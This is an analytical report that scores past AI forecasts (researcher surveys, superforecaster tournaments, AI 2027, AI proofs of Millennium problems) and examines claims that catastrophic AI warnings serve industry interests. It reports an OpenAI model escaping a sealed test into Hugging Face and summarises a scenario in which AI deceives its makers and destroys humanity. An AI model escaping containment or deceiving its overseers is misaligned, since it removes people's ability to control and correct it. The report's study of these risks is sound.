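Many predictions of what AI would be able to do by a given year can now be checked, though nobody can score forecasts of extinction yet. AI researchers and professional forecasters mostly expected slower progress than occurred, especially in mathematics. The best-known overestimates came from famous individuals, who expected AI to take over particular kinds of work within a few years. Writers who feared AI predicted its capabilities fairly well, though some of their dates were too early.

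There is much less evidence for judging predictions of catastrophe. A few warnings of limited harm can now be compared with what happened, and the results are mixed. Events have barely tested the forecasts of extinction.

### When researchers expected human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of its kind, answered in the autumn of 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. The main question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047. The equivalent date had been 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, so the estimate moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included ChatGPT's release.

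It is too early to check the 2047 date, but a shift of that size suggests that researchers had little basis for the earlier dates. Answers within the same survey also depended heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked in which year the chance of machines being able to do every task would reach 50 percent, the answer was 2040. When they named years and asked for the chance in each, the answer was 2057. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, it was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

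Only 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, which is normal for a survey this large but leaves room for bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly helps, because it shows who changes their mind and whether they were right to. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, has run such a panel since 2025. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

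In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If that happens, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. The typical expert therefore still expected AGI much later than the people running AI companies did.

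Some of the researchers' shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked 32 narrow milestones from that survey, such as writing a hit song. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of them by early 2023, and judged that 10 had happened. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than the researchers expected, while game playing and robotics had progressed more slowly.

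Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. If they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or two thirds as long, they would have scored about 0.26 or 0.27.

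That is respectable but not brilliant. Someone who knew that 10 of the 32 would happen, but not which ones, could have scored 0.21 by giving each a probability of 31 percent. The check also ended early in 2023, just as progress was picking up.

### Mathematics

The researchers' largest known error is about mathematics. In 2023 they expected that AI would be able to prove theorems fit for a top journal in 22 years, and solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in 27 years. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize.

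OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed the next day that it was valid.

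Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. The next table includes estimates by Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, and by superforecasters, both reported by Williams. The others come from Grace and colleagues, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

| Who | When they answered | Forecast |
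|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | An even chance by about 2050 that AI can solve such a problem |
| 17 forecasters on Metaculus | From October 2024 | A median of December 2035 for an AI working alone |
| Experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) | 2025 | A 60% chance by 2040 that AI helps to solve one |
| Terence Tao | Not long before the proof | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in perhaps 2050 |
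| Superforecasters | Autumn 2026, after Navier–Stokes | A 10% chance that another problem falls by the end of the year |

The Metaculus question is still open on a strict reading, because it requires an AI that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and Alpöge worked with Claude. One surprise also doesn't discredit the superforecasters' 10 percent estimate, since an event with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. But the errors in the table are all in the same direction, and the researchers' date was more than twenty years too late.

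Panelists who gave low probabilities often argued that these problems need new concepts, and that the current kind of AI only applies known techniques. This claim about AI's limits was reasonable in 2025, but it proved wrong within about a year.

Skeptical reporting could be accurate and still leave readers unprepared. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* corrected an inflated story in August 2026. AI had made progress on a related question about primes, but the Riemann hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The hypothesis was proved about three months later. Titles like Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) usually need correcting, but this one was more or less right.

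Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof, and AI learns fastest where it can find out whether it was right. Williams suggests that a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky takes the proof much more seriously, calling it the long-agreed "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof shows that forecasts putting such mathematics decades away were wrong, but not how far the ability extends.

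Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, suggest that a correct claim about what AI can't do may become outdated within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that people could solve every environment and that the leading models scored under 1 percent. About eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, which suggests that some of the remaining gap came from how the model connected to the test.

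### Forecasters with a record to defend

Skilled general forecasters did no better on AI than people who know about AI, and on some questions they did much worse. The best evidence is a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists also estimated the risk of extinction. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

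Four of the answered questions were about what AI could do. Three used standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI reached it in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
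|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. So a general habit of caution can't explain why they underestimated AI by so much.

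Across individual participants, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. People who worried about extinction were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as people who didn't. The superforecasters thought extinction least likely and were also the most surprised by AI's progress, but the data don't support giving their views on extinction less weight for that reason. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about who understands AI best.

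More recent forecasts have also been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the hard problems on a programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. The problems on this test change, so a later set could be harder.

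In the spring of 2026, the panel estimated how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

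### Forecasters who feared AI

If doomsday hype depends on inflated ideas of what AI can do, we would expect people who fear AI to overestimate its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey from the end of 2024, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better than people, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

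| By the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

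On this evidence, the group didn't exaggerate what AI could do. Its forecasts were too high on one of the four tests and too low on two, and actual revenue was almost twice what it predicted. The group clearly overestimated how much other people would share its worries.

The group also underestimated one danger. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that this rating would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did. A higher rating doesn't mean that any harm has occurred.

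These forecasters were volunteers, most of whom had heard about the survey on X or in a newsletter, and they were predicting only one year ahead. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so accuracy about next year's test scores evidently doesn't show who is right about the next decade.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. The project graded the first months itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which found that most of the scenario's descriptions were on schedule but that measurable progress was roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted.

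The figure of 65 percent combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. The length of the coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the speed predicted by the authors' model, or 0.66 times the speed shown in the graph they first published, which contained an error.

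One can use the 65 percent to move the date. The scenario needed about 2.7 years to get from its publication to superintelligence. At 65 percent of that speed it would take

2.7 / 0.65 ≈ 4.2 years,

which leads to the middle of 2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power, the authors put the final stretch, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. So the title was probably too early by a year or more, on the authors' own reckoning.

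Outside graders were no harsher on *AI 2027*'s predictions. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 of them and classified 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, and 4 as behind. The other 22 were just emerging or not yet testable. In 2025, forecasters at the company FutureSearch had studied the forecasting models behind *AI 2027* and concluded that progress would be slower than it predicted. A year later, FutureSearch (2026) found many of the predictions "scarily close to our reality".

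The authors moved their dates later during 2025, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo brought his date for automated coding forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such revisions are not evasive if they respond to new evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves suspects that such dates follow funding cycles, but the authors gave a reason that others could check, which was that the length of the tasks AI could complete was growing faster.

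So far, the scenario has been right about the part that was easiest to predict. Its authors admit that some of the predictions described things that were already true when it came out. The part that makes it a doomsday story, in which AI deceives its makers and then gets rid of them, is set in the future. The forecasts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made in a widely read 2024 essay are also partly untested. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard named after the essay, finds AI revenue well behind his forecast and leaves open his claim that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

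### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, but there were still too few, and following the advice would have made the shortage worse.

The size of the radiology workforce can help judge the advice, but not the claim behind it that deep learning would soon do better than radiologists. Software could become better than radiologists at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring them, because radiologists also do other work and cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them. Testing the claim would require comparing the error rates of software and radiologists on the same patients.

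The ledger lists what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. Of the five settled so far, the only one that came true was Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Christiano on whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

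The last verdict depends on the grader. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that AI would function "more like employees" in 2025, and its writers rated the prediction "fairly accurate" because companies were already spending heavily on coding agents. Honest graders can disagree about the same year when a forecast doesn't define its terms.

These misses bring up a sweeping claim about people who work in AI, made in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). The line under the article's headline states that "Most of their predictions have been wrong" and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. If this is right, the numbers Hubinger and Christiano give deserve little attention.

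The loudest predictions give Ball's argument some support. All four misses in the ledger came from industry leaders or, in Hinton's case, from someone who worked at Google at the time. But four is a very small sample, and choosing the loudest predictions will produce a disproportionate number of wild ones. A fairer test would use a list drawn up before the results were known.

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field by investors, makes about ten predictions at the end of each edition and grades them in the next. Of the 69 graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. By that count, a third were wrong, or just over half if the partly right ones are treated as misses. The investors graded their own predictions, which probably raised their score, but many of the predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular takeover, which must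 have lowered it.

Most of their misses were errors of timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked it as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They did worst on investment and geopolitics, scoring 38 percent with half credit for partly correct predictions, and best on what companies would build and sell, at 75 percent.

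Ball's claim fits researchers in general even less well. Those surveyed in 2016 predicted roughly the right number of milestones, and those surveyed in 2023 expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred. That error is not a reason to dismiss warnings about powerful AI. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the AI progress that followed more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, so knowing the field seems to have helped a little.

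A narrower version of the claim still holds. When a well-known person in the industry says that AI will transform some line of work by next year, the change will probably take longer. This applies to promises at least as much as to warnings.

### What researchers say about extinction

None of this tests the accuracy of the researchers' estimates of extinction, though people on both sides quote them. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" using three versions of the question, each given to different respondents.

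| What might cause it | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome this bad. Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent is therefore less unusual than many viewers assumed in September 2026. However, his estimate covered ten years, while most of the researchers were asked about either the next hundred years or no fixed period.

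The first and last rows of the table can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made extinction easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention an even larger effect from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other rare events.

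The median probability that researchers give to an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI has stayed low and fairly steady. It was 5 percent in a 2016 survey reported in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), 2 percent among the 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and 5 percent again in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI thirteen years earlier but did not raise their median estimate of the risk, which may seem surprising because an earlier date leaves less time to prepare.

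More than half of the researchers asked in 2023 also said that concern about future risks from AI was due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can consistently believe this and still put the risk at 5 percent. The survey is evidence that many people in the field take the possibility of extinction seriously, and it is evidence against the claim that experts expect it. It can't establish that 5 percent is the right number.

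### Warnings of limited harm

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. The Guardian reported that the program might be "too dangerous to release". OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full version in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

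No flood of machine-written propaganda followed GPT-2's release. OpenAI's caution can't be the whole reason, because anyone could download the full model from November 2019. GPT-2 itself was evidently not very dangerous. But OpenAI had warned only of possible misuse, not of catastrophe, and it was right about the kind of misuse, though about four years early. The counts of news coverage show that by 2023 newspapers were full of stories about swindlers who used much better models to write their emails.

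The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a more recent test. An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would break into websites faster than the owners could repair them. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

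SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Five days is a short time, and the early alarm may have helped by frightening owners into installing updates. The case is evidence against the most dramatic forecast, of immediate and widespread break-ins. It is much weaker evidence on whether the alarm was excessive when people raised it, because the flaws were real and attackers had exploited them on the decoys.

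AI-assisted attacks in general increased that autumn. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many people suspect that AI played a part in these breaches, but the count doesn't show how many involved it.

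The general warning that AI would help criminals attack computers has come true, but the predicted sudden mass break-in did not happen, at least within the first days. The GPT-2 and PHP cases are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because those warnings concerned people misusing a tool, and the victims could repair the damage.

### What survival proves

People sometimes point out that AI was supposed to kill everyone but hasn't. How much this counts against a warning depends on how likely humanity was to survive this long if the warning was correct.

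Take a forecaster who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and spreads the risk evenly. The chance of surviving three years is then

0.9^(3/10) ≈ 0.97.

A skeptic who sees no risk would put it at 1. Both expected three quiet years, so the fact that those years were quiet is little evidence for one view over the other.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much they can. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the forecaster and the skeptic are equally likely to be right. After three quiet years, the probability that the forecaster is right becomes

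(0.5 × 0.97) / (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

It has dropped by less than one percentage point. A forecaster who sees a 30 percent chance within three years takes a bigger gamble. Three quiet years then had a probability of 0.7, and the result is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41.

The next table adds two stronger forecasts, again from even odds against a skeptic who sees no risk.

| Forecast | Chance of three quiet years if it is right | Probability that it is right after three quiet years |
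|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 97% | 49% |
| 30% within three years | 70% | 41% |
| 50% within three years | 50% | 33% |
| Certain within three years | 0% | 0% |

Only the last forecast is refuted outright. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 18 years without a catastrophe to lower the probability that the 30 percent forecaster is right from 50 percent to 10 percent. For the forecaster who predicts a 10 percent risk in ten years, the same drop would take more than two centuries. Society will presumably have to decide what to do about AI before then.

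The median researcher's estimate of a 5 percent chance within a hundred years is even harder to test this way, because it implies a 99.8 percent chance of three years without a catastrophe. The 2023 warnings gave no dates, so no number of years without a catastrophe could refute them, but they deserve no credit for accuracy either.

Forecasters don't spread the risk evenly over time. Coxon expects the dangerous period to begin only once AI can improve itself, so humanity's survival from 2023 to 2026 is not evidence against his view. A long period in which AI does not start improving itself could count against it, though that would test a claim about capability. Christiano's estimate of nearly 50 percent within three years looks easier to test, but it applies only if companies take no proactive steps. If they take such steps and nothing happens, the estimate will remain untested.

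Smaller incidents are also evidence, just as airlines can learn that something is wrong before a plane crashes. Suppose that AI systems are twice as likely to break out of their test environments if the 10 percent forecaster is right than if the skeptic is. A single breakout would then double the odds in the forecaster's favor, while three years without a catastrophe would only multiply them by 0.97. Together they would raise the probability that the forecaster is right from 50 to about 66 percent. The factor of two is invented, and people who argue about these incidents are in effect arguing over what it should be.

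In the best-known case, an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test and into the data platform Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sees this as evidence of poor security rather than of a machine beyond control. She points out, as Ball reports, that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. People could have switched the model off at any time if they had been watching. But the warnings of 2026 were partly about companies moving too fast to be careful, and poor security supports that part of the warnings.

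## Who gains from catastrophic warnings

Critics who call a warning hype usually believe that someone benefits from it. They make three accusations: that talk of doom raises the value of AI companies, that companies use it to obtain rules that shut out competitors, and that it diverts money and political attention from the harm AI already does. Each accusation combines a claim about intent with a claim about effect, and either can be true without the other. For example, a company can profit from a fear it never meant to spread. Whether a company profits from a warning does not make a catastrophe more or less likely.

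### The rally of 2023

Bourne cites figures for the first accusation. By her account, venture capital funding for AI fell steeply in early 2023, and the technology industry then published the pause letter and the extinction statement. In the following weeks, she writes, technology stocks rallied, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index gained more than $4 trillion in value, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, "surged 159%".

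The last figure can't be right. The S&P 500 stood at about 4,000 in the spring of 2023, so a 159 percent rise would have taken it past 10,000. More than three years later, on 14 September 2026, it closed at 7,620, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). It gained 24 percent in all of 2023, Good Morning America reported.

The figure may have a misplaced decimal point, since Fortune (2023) put the gain for the first half of the year at just over 16 percent. But Bourne's source is a Bloomberg Businessweek article of 12 June, before the half-year was over. The figure may instead refer to the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares were up 162 percent for the year by 8 June, according to *As A.I. stocks soar, here’s what top investors like Ray Dalio* (Brewster, 2023).

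In the next table, the Nvidia figure comes from Brewster and the rest come from MarketPulse's *AI FOMO versus economic realities*. The equal-weighted index gives small and large companies the same weight.

| Gain since the start of 2023 | Up to | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, equal-weighted | 20 June | 4.6 |
| S&P 500 | 20 June | 15.7 |
| Nasdaq 100 | 20 June | 38.9 |
| Eight large technology companies | 20 June | 82.3 |
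| Nvidia | 8 June | 162 |

Bourne is right, at least, that there was a rally and that a few technology companies produced most of it. CNN (2023) reported that Bank of America's economists attributed the rally mainly to enthusiasm for AI.

Her dates are the problem, because the reported gains include months before the warnings. Bloomberg's *AI boom drives historic US$5T Nasdaq 100 run* (2023) reports that the Nasdaq 100 gained nearly $5 trillion by 30 June, but it counts from January, almost three months before the pause letter. Bloomberg's *AI Is Becoming the Stock Market’s Answer to Everything* (2023) reports that the median gain among the seven largest technology companies was already 43 percent by 26 May, four days before the extinction statement.

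Investors also had a more ordinary reason to buy, one that didn't depend on warnings of human extinction. Customers were ordering enormous quantities of chips. Gordon (2023) reported that in late May, Nvidia surprised analysts by forecasting $11 billion in sales for a single quarter, and its shares rose more than 24 percent in a day. Bloomberg credited the forecast with adding $454 billion to the value of the seven largest companies that week.

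If the letters were meant to revive venture funding for start-ups, they failed. AI deal-making fell by another 18 percent in the third quarter of 2023, to its lowest quarterly level since 2017, according to Bourne's own footnote. Two nonprofits published the letters. Technology executives signed them, but that is weaker evidence of a sales campaign than if their companies had written them.

### How markets react to a warning

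Economists use event studies to separate one piece of news from everything else that moves a share price. They estimate how far the share would have moved with the market that day, and subtract this from how far it did move:

abnormal return = actual return − β × market return,

where β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market.

September 2026 supplied a day to try this on. Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei called for a deliberate global slowdown in AI development. He cited a risk that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. Altman and Musk agreed with him. On the Monday, Nvidia fell by 3.4 percent and the S&P 500 by 0.5 percent, according to Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. Suppose that Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the market, which is an invented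 figure. Its abnormal return was then

−3.4 − 2 × (−0.5) = −2.4 percent.

That is the opposite of what Bourne's theory predicts, but much else happened that day. Oil prices rose, the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly touched 5 percent, and Xinhua reported that traders saw an 88 percent chance of an interest rate rise two days later. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7 percent in Tokyo, but Altman had also just said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027. That alone would have disappointed SoftBank's shareholders. The communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.8 percent, so not everything connected with AI fell.

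Even a clean measurement of that Monday wouldn't isolate the effect of the executives' warning, because they had also asked for a slowdown, which would mean fewer chip sales. An investor who thought the danger was nonsense but expected the slowdown to happen would still have sold Nvidia.

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small New York firm, published a fictional market report dated June 2028, in which AI agents replace so many workers that spending and then the financial system collapse. The firm labeled it a scenario, not a prediction. The Dow Jones index fell 1.7 percent on the next trading day and the S&P 500 fell 1 percent, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) notes that the sectors in the scenario lost the most, though worries about tariffs contributed.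 So a frightening story that assumes AI is powerful can push share prices down. But this story was about an economic collapse, and many of the companies whose shares fell were ones that AI might replace, not ones that sell AI.

Systematic research has mostly looked at new products. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks, mainly when contributors to a crowdsourced forecast treated the release as good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

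Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in the working paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that the prospect of either doom or abundance should raise long-term real interest rates. People who expect to be dead or rich have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Yet yields fell after the releases, even on inflation-protected bonds. Bond investors therefore don't seem to have taken the releases as a sign that the end of the world was more likely.

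Share prices respond to releases too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the companies whose shares move most closely with AI outperformed others by more around leading developers' releases, though a good part of their advantage built up gradually. *Measuring AI-driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) links days when AI companies' shares all moved unusually far at once to acquisitions, new products, new versions and regulation. Shen found that only one series of AI risk news was reliably linked to expected returns. It was labeled "misinformation", and Shen interprets it as mainly a sign of how clear AI policy is. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point more a month than the least sensitive. The study had no usable series for AI safety failures, so the result does not cover extinction.

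None of these studies tests the effect of warnings. In a good test, researchers would list the warnings before looking at any prices, then compare prices in the minutes before and after each one. They would analyze warnings that call for a slowdown separately from those that don't. Even this test would show only how warnings affect prices, not why people issue them.

Anthropic's high valuation at its stock market debut is, on its own, weak evidence that warnings of catastrophe attract investors. The company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026, two months after its chief executive had called for a slowdown and its staff had talked about AI killing everyone. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the price rose 17 percent on the first day. The warnings evidently didn't deter buyers. They may even have impressed some, but investors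 could also have bought simply because they wanted a share of a leading AI company.

News publishers have a more obvious interest in fear. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that a Guardian article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion article on best-case scenarios. An essay about "God-like AI" was the most read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared. Both examples are popular stories, and nobody collects examples of extinction stories that drew few readers. Still, they suggest why an editor might make a headline more alarming without encouragement from technology companies.

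### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In the AI version, large companies frighten legislators into demanding licenses, audits and security measures. If compliance cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, OpenAI would hardly notice, but a start-up or a university group that gives its models away would have to stop.

The best evidence for the accusation is Altman's testimony to a US Senate committee in May 2023. He proposed a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. The company appears to favor regulation in general but dislike the specific rules that lawmakers propose.

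OpenAI had an answer to the charge that it wanted to crush small competitors. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without licenses or audits. The concession is real, but it would protect small developers only until they became serious competitors.

Freethink lists proposals from people who fear extinction, including shutting down open-source models and banning private commercial AI development. The first would help OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, but the second would end that business. Anyone who argues that the movement works for the industry has to explain both proposals.

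Bourne describes nearly the opposite kind of capture. In her account of "state capture", governments fund the AI sector, open markets for it and hold back calls to regulate it. She may be right, but evidence for her account doesn't support the claim that companies frightened governments into strict rules.

The industry has spent much of its political money on preventing regulation. California's SB 1047, the safety bill that big technology companies lobbied against in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have spared start-ups and burdened the largest developers, whereas regulatory capture would require the reverse. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, major American companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks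 of Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with more than $100 million in pledges that opposes strict AI rules.

Anthropic has spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI regulation. This fits the capture theory better than anything OpenAI has done, since a company that already runs extensive safety tests would lose less than its rivals from a law requiring them. It also fits the theory that Anthropic believes what it says, because a company that feared AI would back the same candidates. Either way, the companies were paying to defeat one another's policies. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign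 groups did poorly in the November elections and that groups favoring safety rules did well.

Warnings also come from people who had something to lose by giving them. When Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the condition. Coxon also gave up unvested shares in Anthropic but kept his stake in OpenAI. Such people can still gain attention, book sales or a job at a nonprofit, but they can't easily gain a share of a monopoly that licensing gives to their former employer.

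Freethink offers a different sort of evidence about motive, which favors the companies, though apparently not by design. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, boasting in 2024 that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Habryka was not a neutral judge of his own forum's importance. But if he is even half right, many executives picked up their fear of AI from a group of amateur philosophers, and some of those executives did so before they had a company to promote, though they could have found a use for the fear later.

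### A shelved model and a lawsuit

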